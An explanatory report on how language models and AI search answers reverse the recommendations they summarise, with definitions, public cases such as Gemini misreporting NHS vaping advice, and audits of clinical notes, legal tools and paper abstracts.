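# How language models reverse the recommendation they are asked to report

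## What it means to reverse a recommendation

A stance reversal is an error in which a language model, asked what a source recommends, reports the opposite. Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more text, and many people now ask them what a health service, court or expert panel has advised instead of opening the document. If the answer reverses the advice, as one AI answer did with NHS advice on vaping, the reader is misinformed even though the answer has the right subject and authority and may read well.

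Researchers use overlapping terms for this error and often count it together with milder ones. One short recommendation, invented for the purpose and credited to an equally invented committee on foot care, is enough to pull the terms apart:

> The committee recommends against offering night splints to adults who have had heel pain for less than six months, because splints raise the risk of falls. It recommends considering night splints for adults whose pain has lasted longer. Manufacturers asked for a recommendation covering all patients, including children. The committee rejects that request for adults and makes no recommendation for children.

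### Stance, polarity, scope and hedging

A *stance* is the position a source takes towards a proposition: for, against or neither. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines it as how an individual "would answer a proposition". A source's stance can therefore change with the proposition. The committee is against night splints for an adult with two months of heel pain, cautiously for them after a year of pain, and neither for nor against them for a child. It has no stance on night splints in general. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) treats this dependence on a specific target as one difference between a stance and an ideology. Stance is also independent of tone. In an example from *Stance Detection*, a writer is thrilled to see Trump out of the White House, so the mood is positive but the stance on Trump is negative.

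In the labelling task that *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes, "neither" means that a reader can infer neither support nor opposition from the text. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) repeats a warning from the stance researchers Küçük and Can that this differs from neutrality, since the author may hold a firm view without showing it. The committee openly declined to take a position on children, but its guideline would get the same label as one that never mentioned them.

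A sentence has negative *polarity* if it denies what it describes and positive polarity if it affirms it. "Do not offer splints" is negative and "withhold splints" is positive, but a committee that writes either one is against splints. "Do not withhold splints" is also negative, but a committee that writes it is for splints. Searching for the word "not" therefore finds only some of the places where a stance could be reversed. The forms of negation in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) also include exclusions such as "besides", affixes such as "un-" and "-less", words with negative meanings such as "refuse", "avoid" and "lack", and antonym pairs in which neither word is negative by itself.

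The *scope* of a negation is the part of the sentence whose meaning it changes. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests finding the negative word and working out its scope as separate steps. Word order alone can change the scope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), "With no job will I be happy" means that every job would leave the speaker unhappy, while "With no job I will be happy" means that the speaker would be happy unemployed. In the committee's first sentence, "not" applies to "offer", so the whole instruction is negative, and the six-month limit only specifies which patients it covers.

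A *hedge* is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "consider" or "limited evidence". NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS in England, tells its authors to use "offer" when the evidence is strong and "consider" when it is less certain. Other panels use more formal grades of recommendation. The invented committee's "consider" is a hedge in the same way as NICE's. Its six-month threshold is a condition. From here on, a *conditional recommendation* means advice that holds only for some people or circumstances.

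*Faithfulness* is agreement between a report and its source, whether or not the source is right.

### The ways a report can go wrong

Each of the following reports departs from the committee's text in one way.

| Error | Wording of the model's report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" dropped | Offer night splints to adults who have had heel pain for less than six months. | Full reversal |
| "Not" added | Do not consider night splints for adults whose pain has lasted longer than six months. | Full reversal |
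| "Not" on the wrong phrase | Offer night splints to adults with heel pain, but not for less than six months. | Full reversal for adults with recent pain |
| Antonym misread | Do not offer night splints to adults with recent heel pain, because splints lower the risk of falls. | Full reversal of the reason; the advice survives |
| Condition lost | Do not offer night splints to adults with heel pain. | Shift of scope |
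| Hedge lost | Offer night splints to adults whose pain has lasted longer than six months. | Shift of strength |
| Rejected view adopted | The committee recommends night splints for all patients. | Full reversal for adults with recent pain; a new stance on children |
| "No recommendation" hardened | The committee recommends against night splints for children. | A new stance where the source had none |

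The lost condition is more dangerous than its label suggests, because whether an error reverses a recommendation can depend on who is asking. The report is only too broad as a statement about adults in general, but it is a full reversal for a patient with a year of heel pain, because the committee would consider splints for that patient and the report rules them out.

Replacing a word with its antonym can reverse a claim without adding "not". *REPAIR* (2026), a paper on scientific search, describes a model that had to write a search query matching a medical document. The document linked microalbuminuria, a small excess of protein in the urine, to an enhanced cardiovascular risk, but the model wrote a query about a decreased risk. The paper attributes this to opposite terms appearing in similar contexts in training text. Antonyms also differ in how completely they reverse a claim. In *Thunder-NUBench*,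 a test of how models understand negation, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that "alive" and "dead" leave nothing in between, whereas a person can be neither happy nor unhappy. "Raise" and "lower" also leave a middle possibility, since splints might have no effect on falls.

Logicians call opposites with no middle ground contradictories and opposites with a middle ground contraries. The distinction explains how "no recommendation" turns into "recommends against". Read literally, "the committee does not recommend splints" is the contradictory of "the committee recommends splints", and it leaves room for a committee with no view. "The committee recommends against splints" is the contrary. People often interpret the contradictory as the contrary. Romoli and Mandelkern's *What's not to like* discusses why "James doesn't think that Marie will be hired" normally comes across as "James thinks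 that Marie will not be hired", although James may have no idea. The verbs it discusses include "think", "want" and "like" but not "recommend", though people seem to interpret "does not recommend" in the same way. Horn's *On the Contrary* notes that the same shift changed the meaning of the French *il ne faut pas partir* from its literal "one need not leave" to "one must not leave". Language models could have learned this habit from human prose, though none of this linguistic work tested a model.

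AI assistants make errors of this kind. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer in which Perplexity said surrogacy was completely banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor forbids it. In another case, Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk in one Georgian broadcaster's material, and concluded that according to the broadcaster there had been no salute.

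A model can attribute a rejected view to the authority that rejected it, because official documents spend so much space on other people's arguments. In the toolkit's example from journalism, Google's Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, though the criticism was not SVT's own opinion. Sometimes the grammar is ambiguous. Collins discusses the sentence "Alger was not a communist, as Joe claimed", which could mean either that Joe called Alger a communist or that he denied it. If the foot-care committee had written that it "does not recommend splints for all patients, as manufacturers proposed", a reader without background knowledge could not tell whether the manufacturers had argued for or against recommending them.

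Published error categories rarely match these distinctions. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), a survey, lists four earlier papers that have a separate class for negation errors. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) instead puts every mismatch in the main predicate into one class and wrong circumstances, such as time or place, into another. *AMRFact* (2023) keeps those classes and generates summaries with chosen types of error. It makes predicate errors by adding or removing a negation or by substituting an antonym, but one of its examples only changes "work" to "leisure". It also counts modality, expressed by words such as "may" and "must", as a circumstance. A total for predicate errors will therefore include many that are not reversals, and lost hedges can end up in the same class as wrong dates.

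Reversals are easier to distinguish from other changes on a scale. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) places stances on five points from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" and uses "flipping" only for a move from one side of neutral to the other. It classes a move from "agree" to "agree strongly" as polarization, and a move away from neutral in either direction as another category. By that rule, the invented stance on children is a serious error but not a reversal, which seems right because the committee had no position to reverse.

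### True and unfaithful at once

Three comparisons are easy to confuse. The first, faithfulness, compares the model's report with its source. The second compares the report with expert consensus. The third compares the source with the facts.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of faulty summaries, shows that a summary can be true but unfaithful to its source, as when a passage says that water has a smell and the summary says that it is odorless. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this answer wrong, while one who studies general knowledge would mark it right. The paper therefore proposes that every evaluation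 specify what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence in a conflict. For a reported recommendation, the document counts as the truth and takes precedence over anything outside it.

Medical cases can be harder because the original recommendation may be wrong. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) includes a claim that the World Health Organization advocates locked boxes for storing pesticides in farming areas, to prevent self-poisoning. A later trial found that lockable containers did not reduce the risk. A model that summarised the original advice as "the WHO advocates locked boxes" would still be faithful to its source, even though the source was wrong. If it summarised the advice as being against the boxes, it would reverse its source while agreeing with the trial, whether by luck or by knowledge.

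Grading against consensus would reward that second model. In the splint example, if most foot specialists favoured early use, a report that wrongly said the committee favoured it too would pass such a test, and a faithful report would fail. The broadcasters' toolkit judges accuracy against either known truth or the cited source, which is reasonable for journalism but means that its accuracy category covers two different standards.

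Some researchers do not think true additions should count as errors. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a summary may draw on background knowledge when the result is factual. In their example, a model summarizing an article about the London mayoral election added the correct year, 2016, which the article never mentioned. Bao and colleagues use the label "benign" for additions a reader would accept. This is reasonable for a missing year, but a reader who asks what the committee recommends wants the committee's position, and general medical knowledge cannot supply that, however sound it is.

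A model's *prior belief* is the answer it would give from training alone. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) measures this with a "closed-book" condition, in which the model gets only a clinical topic and must state the current recommendation. In a "full-evidence" condition, the model also gets the older recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. Comparing the two conditions shows whether the supplied text changed the model's answer.

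### What a percentage is a percentage of

Suppose auditors collect 100 model-written summaries of guidelines. Each summary has 10 sentences and covers 4 recommendations, which makes 1,000 sentences and 400 recommendations. The auditors find 50 errors in total, and 10 of these are reversals, each in a different summary. Reversals then affect 1% of sentences, 2.5% of recommendations and 10% of summaries, and they make up 20% of all errors. A vendor could accurately quote the 1%, and a critic could accurately quote the 20%.

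The number of recommendations of each kind matters too, because the overall reversal rate of 2.5% can hide a large difference between kinds. If 40 of the 400 recommendations advise against something, and 8 of the 10 reversals are among those 40, the model has reversed 20% of the negative recommendations and about 0.6% of the others.

Published figures vary in these ways. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare benchmarks that judge whole summaries with others that judge each sentence. On their own sentence-level test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored about 89% for faithfulness in English. If each sentence independently had about an 11% chance of containing an error, a five-sentence summary would have more than a 40% chance of containing at least one.

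The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In the FaithBench data, GPT-4o's error rate is 39% if only clearly unwanted errors count, 52% if questionable ones are added, and 66% if benign ones are too. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so none of these figures describes ordinary use. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they checked, but the systems that wrote them are now long out of date, and most of that content was added material, which could not have been a reversal. The toolkit's headline figure, that 45% of assistant responses had a significant issue, counts whole responses and includes problems with sourcing and context.

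Checking by hand is slow, so much of the research relies on *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An NLI-based checker takes the source as its premise and the model's report as its hypothesis, and turns the result into a score. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) tests NLI systems on premises where the negation covers only part of a clause, each with hypotheses made by minimal edits. Pairs of texts that differ in one controlled respect are called *minimal pairs*.

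Other researchers examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read out one property from these activations. The study with the pesticide example reports that probes can recover the strength of clinical evidence even though the grades the models give do not reflect it. Similarly, a probe for stance might find "against" in the activations of a model that answered "for".

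## Public AI answers that reversed health advice

In a BBC test in December 2024, Google's AI assistant, Gemini, reversed the NHS's advice on vaping. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes Gemini's sentence in full. The table shows its two clauses beside the matching lines of the NHS's *Vaping to quit smoking*.

| Gemini's clause | The NHS's own text | Result |
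|---|---|---|
| "The NHS advises people not to start vaping" | "Non-smokers and young people under 18 should not take up vaping" | Right for non-smokers and under-18s, but the condition is lost |
| The NHS "recommends that smokers who want to quit should use other methods" | "we only recommend it for adult smokers, to support quitting smoking" | Full reversal |

The NHS calls vaping one of the most effective tools for quitting smoking, and tells smokers that they are roughly twice as likely to succeed with a nicotine vape as with patches or gum. In England, according to the anti-smoking charity ASH, many stop smoking services can offer free vapes, and the government runs a national "swap to stop" scheme. The advice had not changed shortly before the test, since the NHS's *Using e-cigarettes to stop smoking*, last reviewed in October 2022, already told smokers that vaping could help them quit.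 Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) points out that BBC coverage had also explicitly confirmed the NHS's support. Gemini's answer therefore contradicted both the NHS and the BBC.

For pregnant smokers, Gemini's second clause is nearly right. The NHS recommends that they first try licensed products such as patches and gum, though it says vaping is much safer for mother and baby than continuing to smoke. For any other adult smoker who wants to quit, the answer rules out a method that the NHS recommends.

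News outlets described the error differently. The BBC wrote that Gemini "incorrectly said the NHS did not recommend vaping" as an aid to quitting, while The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* said Gemini had claimed that the NHS advises against vaping, which is a stronger statement. The Inquirer's *AI chatbots can't summarize news accurately, says BBC study* got the correction backwards. It quoted Gemini's sentence as a mistake, then said that the NHS "does not recommend vaping as a way to quit smoking". The writer may have missed the word "incorrectly" in the BBC's sentence. An assistant that later searched the web for the NHS's position could find that article and accurately report its false claim.

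### What could have caused the vaping error

Gemini may have produced this answer by dropping the conditions from NHS advice. On the NHS page from 2022, the word "recommended" appears only twice, once where the NHS does not recommend e-cigarettes for non-smokers and once where it names patches and gum as the recommended option in pregnancy. Without the words "non-smokers" and "if you're pregnant", those two lines are almost exactly what Gemini wrote. No published account shows that Gemini used that page, so this is only a reconstruction.

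Mishandled negation is also possible, but dropping a "not" could not explain the reversal, because the NHS's advice to smokers doesn't contain one. The model would have had to apply the "should not" meant for non-smokers to smokers too, and then add "other methods" as the alternative.

The model's answer might instead have come from its training data. Much published material warns against vaping, and a model trained on it could report that a health service does too. The BBC's test cannot distinguish this from misreading because it had no closed-book condition, in which the model answers without access to sources.

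Gemini could also have accurately reported a bad source. The BBC found several answers that relied on outdated articles. In one, Microsoft's Copilot used a live page from 2022 as its only source for the latest on Scottish independence. About a quarter of Gemini's answers had no sources. If the vaping answer was one of those, Gemini may have had no document to misread.

Each of these causes produces the same sentence, so a reader can't tell from the sentence which one led to Gemini's mistake. To tell them apart, a tester would need the exact question, the pages Gemini retrieved, and its answer to the same question with no pages supplied. The BBC warned that different users may get entirely different answers to the same question, so the tester would also need to ask it repeatedly to find out whether Gemini made this mistake routinely or once.

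### How often assistants make this error

In the BBC's study, which was not designed to measure reversals, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the block for the test. According to The Decoder, 45 BBC journalists graded the answers from "no issues" to "significant issues" on seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context.

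The BBC found significant issues in 51% of the answers. That figure covers every kind of problem, including small mistakes that might mislead a reader. The BBC's examples include altered quotations, a wrong market share for Google's Chrome browser, and answers in which ChatGPT and Copilot described politicians as still in office after they had left. In another example, Gemini left it to each individual to decide whether Lucy Letby was guilty, although a court had convicted her. Under this report's definitions, that answer is not a reversal, because it turns a firm position into a neutral one.

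More than 60% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue of some kind, and 46% had a significant issue with accuracy. Digital Content Next gives Gemini a figure of 34% for errors in the use of BBC sources. None of these figures measures how often Gemini reversed a recommendation. The study covered at most 400 answers, from four assistants and 100 questions. The BBC published the vaping answer as an example from this set and did not count how many others were like it.

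In 2025 the BBC led a much larger follow-up, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages. They found significant issues in 45% of the answers, the figure mentioned earlier. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and about a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems. A reversed recommendation could count as an accuracy problem, or as a sourcing problem if the answer attributed the false claim to a publisher, so these totals don't measure how often answers reversed recommendations either. The drop from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of improvement because the second study covered many more countries and languages.

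Another test found the same wrong advice on vaping. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and had its experts review 228 answers. Meta's assistant advised against using vaping to quit smoking, contrary to the NHS. Which? did not publish the assistant's wording or make clear whether it attributed the advice to the NHS. If it did, this was a second reversal of the same recommendation; otherwise, the assistant disagreed with the NHS but did not misreport its advice. Meta did not comment.

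The same test included a clearer failure to follow a source, though the topic was travel rather than health. Copilot listed Which? among its sources but based its advice on other research. When asked whether vaping is worse than smoking, ChatGPT pointed to the discussion site Reddit. An assistant that draws on forum posts can easily contradict the NHS without misreading any NHS text.

None of these studies covers the models of 2026. A small informal test that year did, but it asked about the evidence on nicotine and tobacco, not about any authority's advice. One person asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions, once each, and scored all 40 answers alone. All four assistants correctly said that vaping is less risky than smoking, even when the question suggested the opposite. When the question came from someone who had smoked for 20 years and was considering switching to vaping,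 all four mentioned other methods, and three suggested that vaping was not as good as some of those methods or as quitting nicotine altogether.

The tester found at least one inaccuracy in 28 of the 40 answers, and the errors strongly tended to overstate the risks of the alternatives to smoking or understate their benefits. Careless reading should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern fits better with caution the models learned in training. However, the web pages they searched could have had the same slant. The test used only one run per question and one scorer, so it is too small to show which explanation is right.

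### Pancreatic cancer and high-fat food

Google also places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that one overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. As Tangermann notes in *Google's AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous "Health" Advice*, doctors recommend the opposite. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and said following it could jeopardise a patient's chances of being well enough for treatment.

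Google disputed the investigation. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* quotes its reply that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as the company could tell, the summaries linked to "well-known, reputable sources" and recommended seeking expert advice. Google added that the "vast majority" of Overviews are factual and helpful, and that Overviews are as accurate as its other search features.

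The public record establishes that the Overview contradicted expert advice, but not that it reversed its own sources. Neither Google's quoted reply nor the coverage by Search Engine Journal and Tangermann names the linked pages. If a linked page told patients to eat high-fat food, the Overview reversed that advice, but if the page told them to avoid it, the Overview repeated the page's error.

Google's defence makes it somewhat less likely that the Overview faithfully copied bad advice, because a reputable page on pancreatic cancer should not contain it. The Overview could instead have drawn on a reputable page about pancreatitis, an inflammation of the same organ, and omitted that the advice was for that disease. Doctors often suggest that people with pancreatitis limit fat. The model could also have repeated general healthy-eating advice to cut down on fat that it learned in training, without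 drawing on any page. It could have misread a negation if a source had warned patients not to avoid fat. If the screenshot really was incomplete, the missing part could have contained a qualification.

The Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, drawn from different sources. A later correct answer would therefore not show what went wrong in the first one. Checking whether an Overview reversed its sources would require a saved copy of the whole Overview and its linked pages. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* reports that Google withdrew several health summaries soon after the Guardian's report. The example it describes is a summary about liver tests that took no account of a patient's age, sex or ethnicity.

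A systematic audit gives a better idea of how often Google's answers contradict each other. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. They compared Overviews with featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage copied from a web page as the answer. Both appeared for 322 searches, and three trained coders checked whether the two answers disagreed.

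About a third of the 322 pairs were inconsistent, but most of these differed in their numbers, their conditions or how serious they made a risk sound. Only 1.8%, or about six pairs, were direct opposites, such as "safe" against "unsafe". All of these came from yes/no questions, where they made up 11.1% of pairs. The 11.1% figure is the relevant one for a parent who asks whether something is safe, but it rests on very few cases.

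When two answers contradict each other, the contradiction alone does not show which is wrong or whether either misreported its source. The audit also tested another possible cause of errors, that a leading question biases the answer towards its own slant. Hu and colleagues rewrote yes/no questions in neutral, positive and negative forms, so that "Can infants have juice?" was also asked as whether juice is safe and whether it is unsafe. For 118 questions, all three forms produced an Overview, and the researchers found no evidence that the answers followed the slant of the question. Leading questions are therefore a less likely cause of errors in Overviews on these topics, but one could still have affected Gemini's vaping answer or any other single case.

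On Google's point about expert advice, the audit found that only 11% of the Overviews suggested consulting a health professional. It also found another 157 Overviews that Google had generated and included in the code of the results page but hidden from users. Where a featured snippet also appeared, only 31% of the hidden Overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google therefore seems to be filtering out some of its worse answers but to have missed public examples such as the one on pancreatic cancer.

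### The seizure snippet

Featured snippets have also reversed health advice, and in this case the source is known. In October 2021 a user posted a screenshot of Google's answer to a search about what to do after a seizure. The answer was to hold the person down, put something in their mouth and give mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, lists all three as things not to do. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* reports that The Verge, a technology news site, confirmed the answer at the time and that it had disappeared by late December.

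*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) reproduces the screenshot, which credits a page from University of Utah Health. The hospital had written the list as things not to do. The snippet even kept the hospital's warning that putting something in the mouth can cause tooth or jaw injuries. Another line was an instruction to give the person food or water "until they are alert again", which makes sense only after "do not". Without those words, it means feeding someone who is not yet alert.

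The answer and the hospital's advice can be compared directly, so this case is stronger evidence of a reversal than either of the newer ones. But it is weaker evidence about language models that write their own answers, because Google copied the hospital's words. Copying also leaves little room for a prior belief to have changed them.

Weller and colleagues blame a failure to catch the negation. Their experiment shows that search systems of the period were bad at this. They took pairs of nearly identical documents that differed in a negation and wrote two queries for each pair, each matching a different document. A system passed on a pair if it ranked the right document first for both queries, which random ranking would achieve 25% of the time. Most systems did worse than that, typically because they ranked the same document first for both queries, and the best passed on 50.6% of pairs. Three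 people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

But that experiment tests whether a system can choose between two documents. In the seizure case, Google had already found a suitable document but displayed the wrong part of it. If the hospital put "do not" only once, in a heading above the list, software that copied the list without its heading would have produced the same snippet even if the search system had processed the negation correctly. The screenshot is therefore consistent with either a cropping error or a failure to process negation. Running the same system on a version of the page with "do not" in every line would have helped to distinguish the two, because the change should remove the error only if cropping caused it.

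## Audited summaries of consultations, court rulings and papers

Public incidents can show that AI systems reverse advice, but not how often, because nobody counts the correct answers. In an audit, researchers collect a large set of model-written texts, compare each one with its source and classify the errors, so they count the correct texts too. Recent audits cover doctors' notes, legal research, scientific abstracts and news summaries. None of them counts reversed recommendations separately, so this section uses the closest error class instead.

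### Doctors' notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested how accurately GPT-4 writes notes from medical consultations. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, mostly from mock primary care visits. The experiments produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

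The doctors found 191 sentences that the transcript did not support, which the paper calls hallucinations. It classes 82 as fabrications and 56 as negations, meaning that the output "negates a clinically relevant fact". The rest mixed unrelated topics or guessed at a cause. The 56 negations give three very different rates, depending on the total they are divided by.

| Out of | Rate | What it means to a reader |
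|---|---|---|
| 12,999 sentences | 0.43% | Any one sentence is very unlikely to contain this error. |
| 450 notes | 12.4%, or about one in eight | If the errors are evenly spread, a doctor who signs 24 notes in a day will sign about three with a negated fact. |
| 191 hallucinations | 29%, which the paper rounds to 30% | When a reviewer finds an unsupported sentence, there is a nearly one in three chance that it negates something. |

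A negation error reverses a recommendation only when the negated statement is advice. A note that tells the patient to stop a tablet the doctor said to keep taking reverses the doctor's advice, while a note that records no fever when the patient reported one only gets a fact wrong. According to Asgari and colleagues, the negation errors appeared mostly in the plan section, where a note records what the doctor and patient should do next. If "mostly" means more than half, at least 29 of the 56 errors were in plans, or about one for every 16 notes. This is the audit's closest figure to a rate of reversed advice, but some of those 29 errors may have negated facts that were not advice.

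The errors were also very unevenly spread. In one experiment the model first listed the separate facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, while a prompt without the extra step produced 9. The one-in-eight average therefore includes prompts no clinic would want to use. In another of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. If the totals include those notes, some of the 56 negations may be human mistakes.

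The doctors graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They graded 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. The team estimated the risk from each major error by combining its likelihood with the harm it could do, on a scale from inconvenience to multiple deaths. Asgari and colleagues call negations the most concerning type of hallucination, because someone reading a note without the full context of the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true.

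The notes had fewer major errors after a prompt change, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from fewer reversals. One revised prompt had an instruction to include "ALL important negations", such as the patient having no fever. Across 25 notes, it produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for an earlier prompt. The drop in hallucinations could easily be chance. The revised prompt also had a new template and other new style rules, and the comparison doesn't separate major hallucinations by type.

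The instruction about negations also addresses a different problem, which is that notes may omit things the doctor ruled out. It makes the model write more negative sentences, and the model can negate the wrong thing in each one. The revised prompt did produce slightly more hallucinations than the original baseline, though most were minor.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, and the prompts in the first two experiments came from that product. They conclude that their best prompts produce fewer errors per note than earlier research found in notes written by people. That conclusion benefits the company and rests on only 25 notes per prompt, but the authors published their prompts and reported the experiments that went badly. Notes that their own clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but left out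 less.

An audit of real hospital records found fewer errors of this kind. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 doctors' notes from a San Francisco emergency department. Reviewers found ten "inaccuracies", meaning that the summary got something wrong although the correct information was in the note. At least three of the ten reversed a fact:

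- GPT-4 reported a positive result on a HINTS exam, an eye-movement test that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. The result was negative.
- It reported a CT scan of the pelvis as normal when it was not.
- It recorded that a patient had received acetaminophen, which a doctor had ordered but nobody gave.

Another two inaccuracies are closer to a misreported recommendation, because GPT-4 presented the doctors' interim plan as their final one. In one of these cases, it listed follow-up tests and psychiatric advice for a patient the doctors had since declared safe to discharge.

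Three reversed facts in 100 summaries is well below one in eight. Both teams used versions of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the model is unlikely to explain the difference, but the source might. A written note usually states each finding in full, whereas a patient in conversation may only answer "no", and the model must infer what the "no" applies to. Newer models also seem to make fewer of these errors, since the older GPT-3.5 had inaccuracies in 36 of the same 100 cases, compared with 10 for GPT-4.

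### Court rulings

A court's decision on a legal question is called its holding. Like a guideline that records rejected requests, a written judgment also contains views that are not the court's, such as the losing side's arguments and sometimes a judge's dissent.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. The tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents in a database and a language model writes an answer from them. The companies had advertised this method as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*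 (2026) gives the figures as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's tool and 43% for GPT-4, which had no database to consult.

*Trust But Verify*, a guide for lawyers, takes four common types of error from the study by Magesh and colleagues and lists misunderstood holdings first. The study also found that the tools could present a party's argument as the view of the court. This reverses the ruling if the argument came from the losing side. If it came from the winning side, the answer may give the right outcome but attribute to the court reasoning it never adopted.

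In one of the study's examples, a question to Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI was based on the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage, which she had in fact joined. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. The audit of Google's AI Overviews found that leading questions had no such effect, but those questions did not state a falsehood as fact.

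In another example, Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules for the claim that certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", which roughly means that a court has no power to overlook them. The Supreme Court had held that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional, so the answer probably had the law backwards, but there was no real source for it to reverse.

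The 17% to 33% rate covers more than reversed rulings. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains any false information, such as an invented rule, or if it cites a source that does not support it. Even an answer that is faithful to the document it cites can count. Lexis+ AI, for instance, got the law wrong because it relied on a real and still valid case for an outdated description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court has since overturned.

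Magesh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, one way that a tool could reverse a ruling even when it has the right document. Sometimes a special rule that applies only under certain conditions conflicts with a more general rule. A model may have seen far more text about the general rule in training, and may follow that rule instead of the document.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis AI tools whether Missouri would recognise a defence of temporary insanity. The lawyer said the tools might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence, but the case "does not say what the AI assistant said it says". A lawyer has to read the case to discover this, whereas a quick search is enough to expose an invented one.

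LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that Magesh and colleagues appear to have tested older versions of the products. The objection is fair, since the results first appeared in May 2024, but research from 2026 still cites them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which breaks answers into separate claims and checks each against the retrieved documents, cites the earlier finding of errors in about one query in six. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeats the range of 17% to 33%. It also describes a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who had written several court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

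Most of the newer counts concern invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. A reversed holding is harder to count because the case is real and the citation may be correct. For example, a model could quote a dissent word for word, cite the right case, and still report the opposite of what the court decided. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask what kind of claim each source can support, since a dissent does not carry the same authority as a controlling statute.

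### Scientific papers and news

Models from 2026 still reverse findings when they summarise a scientific paper. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, gave five models the full text of their own unpublished paper and asked each for an abstract. They found eight errors and classed two as "finding inversion". The paper compares summaries by people with summaries by the same five models. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude's summaries were closest to the human ones, followed by GPT's, but the paper found that GPT's were closest. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a finding about *self-preference*, a model's tendency to give its own work higher marks. It wrote that self-preference mainly raised scores for informativeness and faithfulness, which the researchers corrected to coherence and conciseness.

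Neither error needs a missing or extra "not". Both models put the right items in the wrong places in a comparison.

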